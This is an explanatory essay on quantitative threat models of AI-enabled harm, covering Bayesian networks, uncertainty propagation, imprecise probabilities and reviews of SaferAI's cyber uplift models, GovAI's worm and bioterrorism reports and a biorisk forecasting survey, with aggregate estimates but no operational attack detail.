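The most informative way to represent dependence is a common parent node. The analyst might add a node for the firm's security, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. Using invented figures, suppose the probability of access is 26 percent and the transfer factor is 0.6 if security is weak, compared with 14 percent and 0.4 if it is strong. The overall means are still 20 percent and 0.5, but the mean of their product is 6 percent higher than under independence. The parent node also explains the correlation and lets the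 analyst update both estimates using evidence about security, so both rise if an audit finds it weak.

Murray and colleagues prefer this method, and their benchmark scores partly serve as such parents, since a better AI system makes several steps in an attack easier at once. Their networks still omit some links between steps. Each step is recorded only as a success or a failure, so a noisy break-in counts the same as a quiet one, although only the noisy one is likely to alert the defenders and make later steps harder.

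When nobody can name the common cause, an analyst can impose the correlation directly with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. In the usual version, the analyst draws two correlated values from a normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. A draw at the 90th percentile for access might then be paired with one at the 85th for the transfer factor. Many copulas have the same overall correlation but differ in how often both inputs are extreme at once, and there is seldom enough data to choose between them. Murray and colleagues mention copulas but leave them out for simplicity.

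Their practice of drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time captures some dependence without extra work. Suppose the three experts who put access at 10, 20 and 30 percent put the transfer factor at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 (also invented). Multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging gives 0.113, while multiplying the two averages gives 0.10. The method preserves each expert's general optimism or pessimism, but the simulation still treats the uncertainties within one expert's answers as independent. The method also cannot be used after the analyst has merged the experts into a single curve. The running example did that when it replaced three separate distributions with Beta(4, 16), so it would now need a copula to restore the dependence.

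### Which input matters most

An analyst with time for one more study needs to know which input contributes most to the spread. When the result is a product of independent inputs, there is a simple way to work this out. Let $c$ be the relative uncertainty of a quantity, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. Then

$$1 + c^2_{\text{total}} = \prod_i (1 + c_i^2).$$

The squared relative uncertainty is 0.19 for access, 0.09 for the transfer factor and 0.055 for the test. The formula gives a squared relative uncertainty of 1.19 × 1.09 × 1.055 − 1 = 0.37 for the success rate, so its relative uncertainty is √0.37 = 0.61. The test, which is the only input based on real data, contributes the least uncertainty of the three.

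| What the analyst learns | Relative uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.61 |
| 60 successes in 100 test runs instead of 6 in 10 | 0.55 |
| The exact success rate in the test | 0.55 |
| The exact transfer factor | 0.51 |
| The exact access rate | 0.39 |

Running ten times as many tests on this network would reduce the figure only slightly, and running even more would add almost nothing. Evidence on access equivalent to another 20 observations would reduce it more, to 0.51. This is awkward for AI developers, who can order more test runs in an afternoon but have no easy way of finding out how often criminals get into firms.

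Holding the containment node fixed has not distorted this comparison much. Including uncertainty about the defenders' median response time, estimated from the ten staged intrusions, would raise the total only from 0.61 to about 0.63. The higher figure still excludes uncertainty about the attackers' median of 10 hours, which is an invented value.

The formula doesn't work for models that mix products with OR combinations, or for correlated inputs. In those cases the analyst can still rank the inputs by simulation, fixing one at a time and seeing how much the result's distribution changes. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues measure that change with Borgonovo's delta, which takes account of the distribution's whole shape as well as its variance, and they found that no single factor dominated. They also suggest identifying which input most raises the upper end of the risk estimate and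 which disagreement between experts most affects the result.

A large uncertainty is worth reducing only if the answer could change a decision. Suppose each successful intrusion costs the firm 5 million dollars, and a new defence would halve the success rate for 1.5 million dollars a year (both figures are invented). At the mean rate of 4.2 percent, the defence saves about 2.1 million dollars a year on average, so the firm should buy it. The defence breaks even at a rate of 3 percent, and there is nearly a 40 percent chance that the true rate is lower.

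If the firm could learn the true rate before deciding, it would avoid a bad purchase in those cases. The average gain would be about 200,000 dollars for a one-year decision, so no research could be worth more than that to the firm. More test runs would be worth far less, since they would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. If the defence cost only 100,000 dollars, it would pay for itself at almost any plausible rate, and the firm should buy it without further research.

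### SaferAI's simplifications and the tails

SaferAI's models leave out several of these refinements. Murray and colleagues say the omissions keep a first version simple, but most of the omissions make extreme outcomes look less likely than they are.

The biggest simplification is to run one loop instead of two. Each draw supplies one value for every input, and the model calculates the expected annual damage directly from these values. The output is a distribution for the expected annual damage, not for the damage in a given year.

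In the running example, at 5 million dollars per success, the expected annual loss has a 90 percent range of roughly 1 to 9 million dollars and a less than 0.1 percent chance of exceeding 20 million. But the chance that the firm actually loses at least 20 million dollars next year, through four or more successes, is 2.2 percent. One loop can support a statement such as "we are 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds a certain amount", but not "there is a 5 percent chance of losing more than this amount next year", which is often what decision-makers want to know, as Murray and colleagues recognise.

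Their defence is stronger than it looks in this example, because their models estimate worldwide damage. Over thousands of small, independent attacks, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so actual damage would be close to expected damage. That argument fails if a few very large attacks account for much of the total.

Such attacks also make the expected damage hard to estimate. Suppose 99 percent of successful intrusions cost 3 million dollars and 1 percent cost 203 million (invented figures). The average is 5 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary cases would confidently say 3 million. Murray and colleagues ask only about averages, so they depend on experts to include rare disasters, which they acknowledge people find difficult. They recommend modelling the tail separately, which here would mean asking experts how much an ordinary intrusion costs and how often an extreme one occurs.

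They also set the leak term for unlisted paths to zero. If unlisted paths added an independent 1 percent chance of success per campaign (an invented figure), the annual chance of at least one success would rise from 52 to 61 percent. For a firm at the 5th percentile, it would rise from 20 to 34 percent, but at the 95th only from 85 to 88 percent. A leak therefore matters most when the modelled path looks safe. If an analyst calculated a one-in-10,000 chance of success for the listed path, an unlisted path with a one-in-1,000 chance would make the total eleven times as high.

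The fourth omission is the link between success and the number of attackers. If the number of campaigns were proportional to the success rate, with 20 campaigns at the mean rate, the expected number of successes would be 37 percent higher, because the squared relative uncertainty of the rate is 0.37. At the 95th percentile of the rate, the firm would face 43 campaigns instead of 20 and could expect 3.9 successes instead of 1.8. Assuming no link at all is extreme, but so is assuming strict proportionality, since the supply of capable criminals is limited and they have other targets.

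Some simplifications could raise the estimate rather than lower it. The models largely leave out how defenders might respond, including with AI of their own. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If they are wrong, the omission makes the estimated risk too high.

### Intervals instead of single distributions

Every calculation so far has needed a full probability distribution for each unknown. Some statisticians think nobody knows enough to justify one. The best-known alternative is imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). It gives an event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The lower probability is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least you would accept for selling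 one. Someone who knows a coin is fair would buy or sell a ticket on heads at about 50 cents, while someone who knows nothing about the coin might pay at most 10 cents and sell for no less than 90.

*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) objects to ordinary probability on the grounds that a single probability can't capture both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick's distribution over frequencies and a simulation with two loops both already partly answer this objection.

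The critics can reply that the analyst still has to choose such a distribution. Suppose an attack has two independent steps and she knows nothing about either, so she treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each. Multiplying the two rates gives an average success rate of 25 percent for the whole attack and only a 15 percent chance that the true rate is above one half. If she had treated the whole attack as one step, both figures would have been 50 percent. Splitting the attack in two has made her fairly confident that it will usually fail, even though she has no more evidence.

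This problem is worst when there is little evidence and the stakes are high. *Concerns, Challenges, and Directions of Development for the Issue of Representing Uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) questions whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophic events. It discusses alternatives others have proposed, including interval probabilities, qualitative methods and possibility measures, which grade how plausible each value is without requiring the grades to add up to one.

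The simplest alternative to Monte Carlo simulation is to multiply the low ends of the input ranges together, then the high ends. In the running example, the 90 percent ranges are 7 to 36 percent for access, 35 to 80 percent for the test and 0.25 to 0.75 for the transfer factor. With containment fixed, the success rate per campaign is then between 0.4 and 15 percent, and the annual chance between 8 and 96 percent. Monte Carlo simulation gave 20 to 85 percent from the same inputs. Its range is narrower because it treats three low or three high values together as unlikely, which is correct only if the inputs are roughly independent. The wider range holds however the inputs depend on each other, provided each is within its own range.

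A probability box, or p-box, keeps more of the information. It has two cumulative curves, and the true distribution can lie anywhere between them. *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (2013) emphasises that a p-box does not treat any of the distributions it allows as more likely than the others. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) points out that a p-box becomes an ordinary distribution if its two curves coincide. An analyst can therefore use p-boxes for some inputs and ordinary distributions for others.

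The case for single distributions is mainly practical. An annual chance between 8 and 96 percent reflects the uncertainty but hardly helps the firm decide. The estimated success rate per campaign ranges from 0.4 to 15 percent, which includes the 3 percent at which the new defence breaks even, so the firm would need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. With a single distribution, it could compare the expected success rate with 3 percent and would not need that rule. Intervals also discard information, because the experts did not consider 7 percent as plausible as 20. The ends of an interval are judgements too, and an expert who can't justify a distribution may be no better able to justify a firm lower limit of 7 percent.

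Imprecise methods also require more work. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) notes that they need more complex mathematical tools than ordinary probability. Murray and colleagues accepted that these methods represent the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, but chose Bayesian networks partly because imprecise models can require a lot of computation.

*Methods for representing uncertainty* (Zio and Pedroni, 2013) compares the methods by how well they inform the decision-maker. By that standard, the running example should mostly use distributions. The access estimates came from a structured process and the test result from counted runs, so there is some basis for the shapes of their distributions. The transfer factor has the weakest support, because nobody has compared this kind of test with real intrusions.

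The analyst could therefore keep distributions for access and the test but let the mean of the transfer factor range from 0.3 to 0.7, without saying which value is more likely. Running the simulation at both ends, with the estimate still counted as ten observations, gives an annual chance of at least one success between 36 and 64 percent. She would report that range next to the 52 percent and explain that the range comes from varying the transfer factor alone.

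## What completed models have estimated

Researchers have completed only a few threat models that run from an AI capability to an amount of harm. SaferAI has published nine on cyber attacks. The Centre for the Governance of AI has published one on computer worms and one on bioterrorism, and the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts on biological risk.

### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

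In their December 2025 cyber report, Murray and colleagues estimated how much the yearly economic damage from nine types of attack would rise if every attacker had unrestricted use of an AI system. They considered two levels of capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best results they found were about 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that outsiders had reported for a reward. The second was a hypothetical "saturated" system that could reliably do every task on both benchmarks.

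Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The estimates for the other scenarios came from simulated experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected damage with late-2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud with altered invoices | Amateur | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
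| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher, though attacks were no likelier to succeed |
| Phishing for passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Denial of service | Crime group | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | Crime group | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | Crime group | Lower |
| Sabotage of a smaller power company | Leading state cyber unit | Higher |
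| Sabotage of a large power company | Leading state cyber unit | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms maker | Top state cyber unit | Lower |

Expected damage was higher still with the saturated system, which can do every benchmark task. For the large power company, the simulated experts judged that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that the saturated system probably could. If this is right, the risk from some attacks could change little over several generations of AI and then jump.

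The two decreases are probably flaws in the estimates. The simulated experts argued that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But an attacker can stop using a tool that makes things worse, so access to it shouldn't reduce the damage much.

Murray and colleagues identify a second, purely statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million, with limits of $0.5 million and $6.5 million (invented figures), the PERT formula gives a mean of $1.83 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $1 million but sets the limits at $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. The model then shows a 45 percent drop in ransoms, even though the simulated expert did not predict one.

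The same error could affect the seven scenarios where damage rose, in which case their estimates would understate the uplift. The count of seven out of nine is therefore less informative than it looks.

Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift. They also used the paired scenarios to check whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small firms grew, but the number attacking large firms hardly grew. In the power company pair, the number of attackers rose more for the large company, but the number of successful attacks rose more for the small one.

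### Which factors raised the risk

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed to the change. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors together, the method reduces to comparing logarithms. If $g_i$ is the mean of factor $i$ with AI divided by its baseline mean, the factor's share is

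$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln g_i}{\sum_j |\ln g_j|} \times 100\%.$$

Dividing the increase in damage among the factors requires logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubles both the number of attackers and the chance of success, damage quadruples, and each factor accounts for half of the increase on a log scale.

No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure.

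The models describe the attack itself using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. The report's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics with the most uplift, and its results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied between scenarios. Initial access was among the largest contributors to uplift in many of them, but its estimated chance of success fell in some.

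### The ransomware model in numbers

The model of ransomware against small firms is the easiest to examine, because Murray and colleagues published its inputs in full. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims have 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4 percent chance of success, and each success costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total cost of roughly $102 million a year.

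The table compares the main baseline estimates with the simulated experts' most likely values:

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running the attackers' code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 70% | 71% |
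| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Each of these changes is modest, but together they are large. Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps, including four that hardly change, gives a chance of success that rises from 6.4 percent to 11 percent with late-2025 AI and 14 percent with saturated AI. Multiplying through to the damage gives about $260 million a year with late-2025 AI, two and a half times the baseline, and about $590 million with saturated AI, nearly six times the baseline. By the logarithmic formula, the chance of success accounts for about three-fifths of the rise in damage with late-2025 AI. It accounts for just under half of the rise with saturated AI, because the number of groups grows more.

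These products are only a rough guide because they ignore the spread of the estimates. In the full simulation, the most likely damage was $103 million with late-2025 AI (90 percent range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with saturated AI ($30 million to $2.9 billion). Each range spans a factor of about 100 or more, and the two largely overlap.

The simulated $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. Comparing the chances of success in the same way would wrongly suggest that AI makes attackers worse, because the simulated distribution peaks at 1.6 percent and the baseline is 6.4 percent. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing means with means.

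The baseline also contains a good deal of judgement. For ransoms, Murray and colleagues started from a survey's average payment of $106,000 among firms of this size. They treated this figure as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey, to get a mean of $550,000. They then assumed that 30 percent of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would matter less than a similar error in the recovery cost, which makes up four-fifths of the damage.

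The ransom figures were checked against an outside total. When scaled up to all the criminals who carry out such attacks for ransomware suppliers, the model implies about $600 million in ransoms a year, compared with the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. The agreement is reassuring about the size of the baseline, but it isn't evidence about recovery costs or uplift from AI.

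### Where the human experts disagreed

The nine human experts who estimated this scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. If the baseline probability of initial access is 60 percent, AI can make it at most 1.67 times as likely, whereas the number of groups could grow tenfold.

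The experts' arguments suggest that there is also more to disagree about. Their disagreements were mostly about how criminals run their businesses. Some said that AI can't remove the main obstacle for new groups, which is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier. LockBit, a well-known supplier, asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to manage without a supplier by using old, freely available ransomware. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some thought AI could automate the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the attention that more attacks would bring.

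The chance that a victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities. The experts disagreed about whether a system good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

The resulting distribution for total damage had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile. A few high estimates can have this effect in an equal-weight mixture. In an invented example, eight experts expect damage to double and a ninth expects it to rise fiftyfold. The mean is then a more than sevenfold rise, although nobody predicted anything close to that. An analyst should also report the median and check how much the mean depends on any one expert.

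Some experts also made plain errors. One gave a value only a third of the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

### How well the two benchmarks fit

The weakest part of the nine models is the connection between the benchmarks and the factors. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench for the early stages of an attack, where it fits fairly well. They used Cybench for the size of the ransom because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might strengthen the attackers' position. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. For a factor like this, the benchmark score adds little, and the experts are estimating the effect of AI in general.

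The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks, or because its five chosen tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

Converting a score into a level of capability introduced further error. The experts judged an AI system that could do a given task and every easier one, but real systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. They then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

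The human panel had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so Murray and colleagues used the hardest of these that fell within the first 14. They rank their chosen task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, their rule would have selected the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for late-2025 AI should probably be lower.

### Computer worms

The two reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI start from what people could do with AI's help, so they don't need to interpret benchmark scores. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti, concerns worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. It identifies one main bottleneck, developing "elite exploits" that work against widely used software and spread without any user action.

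Halstead and Righetti combined historical cases with a model of how many attackers have the capability, how many are willing to use it and how much damage would follow. They concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the additional damage could plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

They also ran a pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters considered a world where this capability was widely available. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Those figures imply that AI would account for between half and four-fifths of the expected damage.

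The survey was small, and the underlying evidence is fragmentary, as Halstead and Righetti emphasise. Their use of medians also makes the results hard to compare with SaferAI's. If, for example, eight experts expected damage to double and one expected a fiftyfold rise, the median would be a twofold rise and the mean more than sevenfold. Medians limit the effect of one extreme answer, but for worms that answer may be the important one, because a single event can cause most of a decade's damage.

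The respondents agreed on the rough size of the risk but disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce it.

### Biological attacks

Righetti's 2025 report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a similar approach. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a study of the wider operation also gives significant results. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Righetti puts this at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

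If the 10,000 deaths come from the increase of half a percentage point, the estimate assumes that the average epidemic would kill about 2 million people. The damage figure is based on $12 million per death. With the same two probabilities but an average of 20,000 deaths per epidemic, the estimate would be only 100 expected deaths a year. The severity of the epidemic, which no test of an AI system can measure, therefore matters at least as much as the effect of AI.

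The increase in risk also depends on the starting level of skill. If the chance of an epidemic were proportional to the share of people with the ability, raising that share from 2 to 12 percent would multiply the risk by six. Adding the same 10 points to a starting share of 20 percent would raise the risk by only half.

Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, with high uncertainty. This supports the report's estimates, although reviewers who have read an estimate may stay close to it.

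In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The second estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

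The survey's fivefold rise is close to Righetti's sixfold one, but Righetti considered only lone attackers, while the survey covered every human cause, including accidents and actions by states. The survey's safeguard result is more directly useful to a policymaker than a risk estimate alone, because it suggests the experts thought most of the added risk was avoidable.

### From a capability to an estimate of harm

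All these studies combine a statement about AI capability with judgement about its consequences, but they divide the work differently:

| Study | Capability assumed | Evidence that AI has reached it | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | AI solves certain benchmark tasks | A benchmark score | The effect on each step, the number of attacks and the damage |
| Worms | A quarter of moderately skilled attackers can develop elite exploits | A trial with people of that skill | Who would attack, and the damage |
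| Bioterrorism | 10 percentage points more undergraduates can synthesise a pathogen | A laboratory trial | Who would attack, and the deaths |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists on a test | A test score | Everything between the test and an epidemic |

A benchmark score is easy to obtain, but experts must then make a long chain of inferences from it. A trial with people leaves them less to judge, but it is slow, and nobody could ethically run one for the complete attack. A trial result therefore seems a better starting point when the harm depends on whether unskilled people can do something difficult. Scores are more practical for a developer who has to assess a new model within weeks.

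The studies also differ in that SaferAI asked about each step on the path to harm, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the final risk. The main argument for asking for the final risk directly is that a model built from steps can omit large effects. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will attempt it, and if losses mount, firms will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out both effects, but experts who estimate the total can allow for them.

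In SaferAI's experience, however, experts find narrow questions easier, though they interpret even those differently. Two experts who give the same total may have imagined quite different attacks. Building an estimate from steps also lets readers see which step the experts disagree about. SaferAI hopes eventually to ask about both the steps and the total, and to use the answers about the total to check the detailed model.

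This check would be easy to add to the running example. Suppose the analyst tells the three experts AISI's test result and asks directly for the annual chance of at least one successful intrusion. They say 20 percent (an invented answer), while the model gives 52 percent. With 20 independent campaigns a year, 20 percent corresponds to a success rate of 1.1 percent per campaign, about a quarter of the model's mean of 4.2 percent. The analyst could then ask the experts which of the three nodes they think is too high. They might name one, or realise they had not considered how quickly small chances add up over 20 campaigns.

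### Capability levels that AI has since reached

Some of the hypothetical systems in these studies now exist. SaferAI's estimates for saturated AI assume a system that can do every Cybench and BountyBench task. Models have since saturated Cybench, which roughly meets half of that condition but doesn't by itself show that the estimates describe current AI. The estimates labelled "state of the art" describe AI that is now a year old, so an analyst shouldn't use them for current models.

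Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to reach the virology level in 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, before the institute published the survey. Taken literally, the experts' forecast of 1.5 percent a year has applied since then. But experts who thought the result was years away probably imagined that AI would have advanced in many other ways by then. Their forecast partly reflects those other advances, so it may be too high for a system that passed the test early. The analyst should ask the experts again once they know that AI has passed.

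There is no sign yet that AI has met Righetti's condition. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better on the main laboratory outcome than those without. The 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so a 10-point rise lies just outside it. The trial used models from mid-2025 and a somewhat different task, so it is evidence only about last year's AI.

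The worm condition is harder to check, because it concerns the share of moderately skilled attackers who would succeed. RAND found that people without cyber expertise can solve hard capture-the-flag challenges with AI agents. This is some evidence that moderately skilled attackers could succeed, but those challenges are far easier than developing an elite exploit.

### Replacing the two benchmarks

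SaferAI thinks the main limitation of the cyber models is probably their reliance on two benchmarks. Some of its experts objected that the task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI is now working to add cyber ranges (simulated networks like AISI's), analysis of transcripts from AI systems' test runs, incident trackers and other public evidence.

Each of these would help estimate different factors. A cyber range tests several steps of an attack together, as The Last Ones does for technical completion in the running example. Transcripts can show whether a system succeeded by a method that would work on a real network. Neither provides much evidence about how many groups will attack or how often, the quantities on which SaferAI's human experts disagreed most. Incident data are the most relevant evidence for those quantities, although criminals publish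 little about their operations and victims often do not report attacks.

Using several indicators at once would also require many more estimates from each expert. The ransomware model, with one indicator per factor, needed 50 estimates from each expert. If each of its ten factors depended on three indicators with five levels each, there would be 125 combinations per factor, and each expert would have to make 1,250 estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest identifying the combinations of scores that are likely to capture a rise in risk and asking only about those. An analyst could also drop combinations that rarely occur, such as a high score on a cyber range with a low score on isolated puzzles.

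## Testing the estimates and deciding what they can be used for

Adding indicators would make a threat model more detailed, but an analyst would still have to check whether its estimates are any good. Jackson and colleagues warn that it isn't enough to check how well a network fits the available data, or to ask experts whether they broadly agree with it, because nobody has objective data on intolerable AI risks. They suggest adapting seven tests from Pitchforth and Mengersen's *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (2013).

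### From structure to prediction

Jackson and colleagues describe five of the tests without ranking them, but some are much easier to pass than others. The three easiest concern the model's structure. Nomological validity means that the nodes and arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold. Face validity means that specialists think the model measures what it is meant to measure. Content validity means that the model leaves out no important variable, such as the discovery of unknown software flaws. These checks take little effort and can expose a missing step, but they hardly test the numbers. The running example's sequence (access, technical completion, finishing before containment) is just as realistic with a 2 percent chance of access as with a 90 percent chance.

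A slightly harder test, not among the five, is to change an input and check whether the result changes sensibly. If the defenders' median containment time falls from 24 to 12 hours, the attackers' chance of finishing first should fall, and it does, from 71 to 55 percent. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes failed this kind of test by estimating a lower risk for a more capable AI system. A failure can be hard to interpret, though, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the experts' judgement of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking. A pass is weak evidence that the estimated level of risk is right, because the results of a model whose probabilities were all ten times too low would still change in the right directions.

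Concurrent validity means agreement with other measures of the same risk, such as the results of red-team exercises. Comparing an estimate with another measure can reveal that the estimated risk is too high or too low, provided that the other measure is independent. The ten staged intrusions in the running example can't confirm the defenders' response times, because the analyst used them to estimate those times. Even independent methods may both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues note.

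Predictive validity is the hardest to achieve, since the modeller can't adjust the model to fit events that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues propose testing the network on past events, by giving it only the data from before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident. One of their examples is a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. This test is weaker than a real forecast, because the modellers know what happened and may have chosen their nodes accordingly. A single incident also can't show that a probability was wrong. A model that gave such a campaign a 10 percent chance was not necessarily wrong, although the incident supports it ten times as strongly as a model that gave 1 percent.

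### Three falsified estimates

SaferAI relies heavily on expert review, and Murray and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether it works. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them, and then gave the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three falsified probabilities.

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
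|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's systems | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. That seems too strong. They had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. They also don't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates. A reviewer who objected to all twelve estimates would be certain to catch the three false ones, and one who objected to six at random would have a 9 percent chance of catching all three. Three false values is also a very small sample. With the same uniform prior as for the ten test runs, the 95 percent interval for his detection rate is 40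 to 99 percent.

The errors were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. Since the reviewer called increases of 20 and 35 points only "a little high", he might have missed one of 10 points. Errors of that size compound across steps. If an attack has five steps and the analyst puts each at 60 percent instead of 50, the whole attack looks two and a half times as likely as it is.

Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer and the team had similar beliefs. They may well have read the same industry reports, and the team's notes on all three steps warned that the source material was weak. A better experiment would use several reviewers, vary the size of the errors, leave out the warnings and count false alarms. It would still measure only how well reviewers notice departures from expert opinion. To find out whether expert opinion is accurate, an analyst has to compare it with actual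 outcomes.

### Why rare harms are slow to test a model

Outcomes arrive slowly when the harm is rare. Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent (invented figures). After $n$ years without an attack, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n ,$$

which reaches 10 only after about 254 years. A single attack would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 10 immediately, but nobody wants to learn that way.

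Evidence accumulates faster for more common harms, but a model with wide ranges is still hard to refute. In the running example, the annual chance of at least one success averages 52 percent, with a 90 percent range from 20 to 85 percent. If an analyst followed 100 equally vulnerable firms for a year, the model would be compatible with successful attacks on about 20 to 85 of them. The range is wide because the analyst knows little, so few results would count strongly against the model.

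She can test the intermediate nodes sooner. A year with 20 campaigns gives only one annual outcome but 20 observations of whether attackers got in. Under the distribution for access, Beta(4, 16), the expected number of entries is four, and the chance of ten or more is only about 3 percent. If attackers got in ten times, she would have good reason to doubt the estimate, even if nobody stole any records. Updating would give Beta(14, 26) and raise the mean from 20 to 35 percent. For this test, the firm would have to count the campaigns it blocked as well as those that got through. Checking the nodes one at a time can't show whether the model combines them correctly, since the errors may be in how the nodes depend on each other.

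Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions about cyber uplift studies before the results are known, which they expect to be the least noisy check available. They also want to compare their models with data from threat-intelligence companies and from firms such as Google and Microsoft, which face enough attacks to notice a change in a single step of an attack. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can do every BountyBench task, attacks per group will rise by enough that such companies should be able to see it.

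AI capabilities and crime both change constantly, so it's hard to attribute a trend in crime data to one level of capability. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the best closed systems and the best open-weight ones (whose parameters anyone can download) at each date, because criminals can use the two in different ways.

### When the predicted losses don't appear

If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the recorded losses barely move, Murray and colleagues would treat this as significant evidence against the model and review its inputs. Suppose the model predicts a rise from 100 million to 1 billion dollars a year, while recorded losses rise only to 110 million (all invented). Several things besides a bad model could explain the gap:

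| Possible explanation | What it would take to explain the gap alone | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers used the AI system | Its users had caused only about 1% of the baseline damage | Incident investigations; developers' misuse records |
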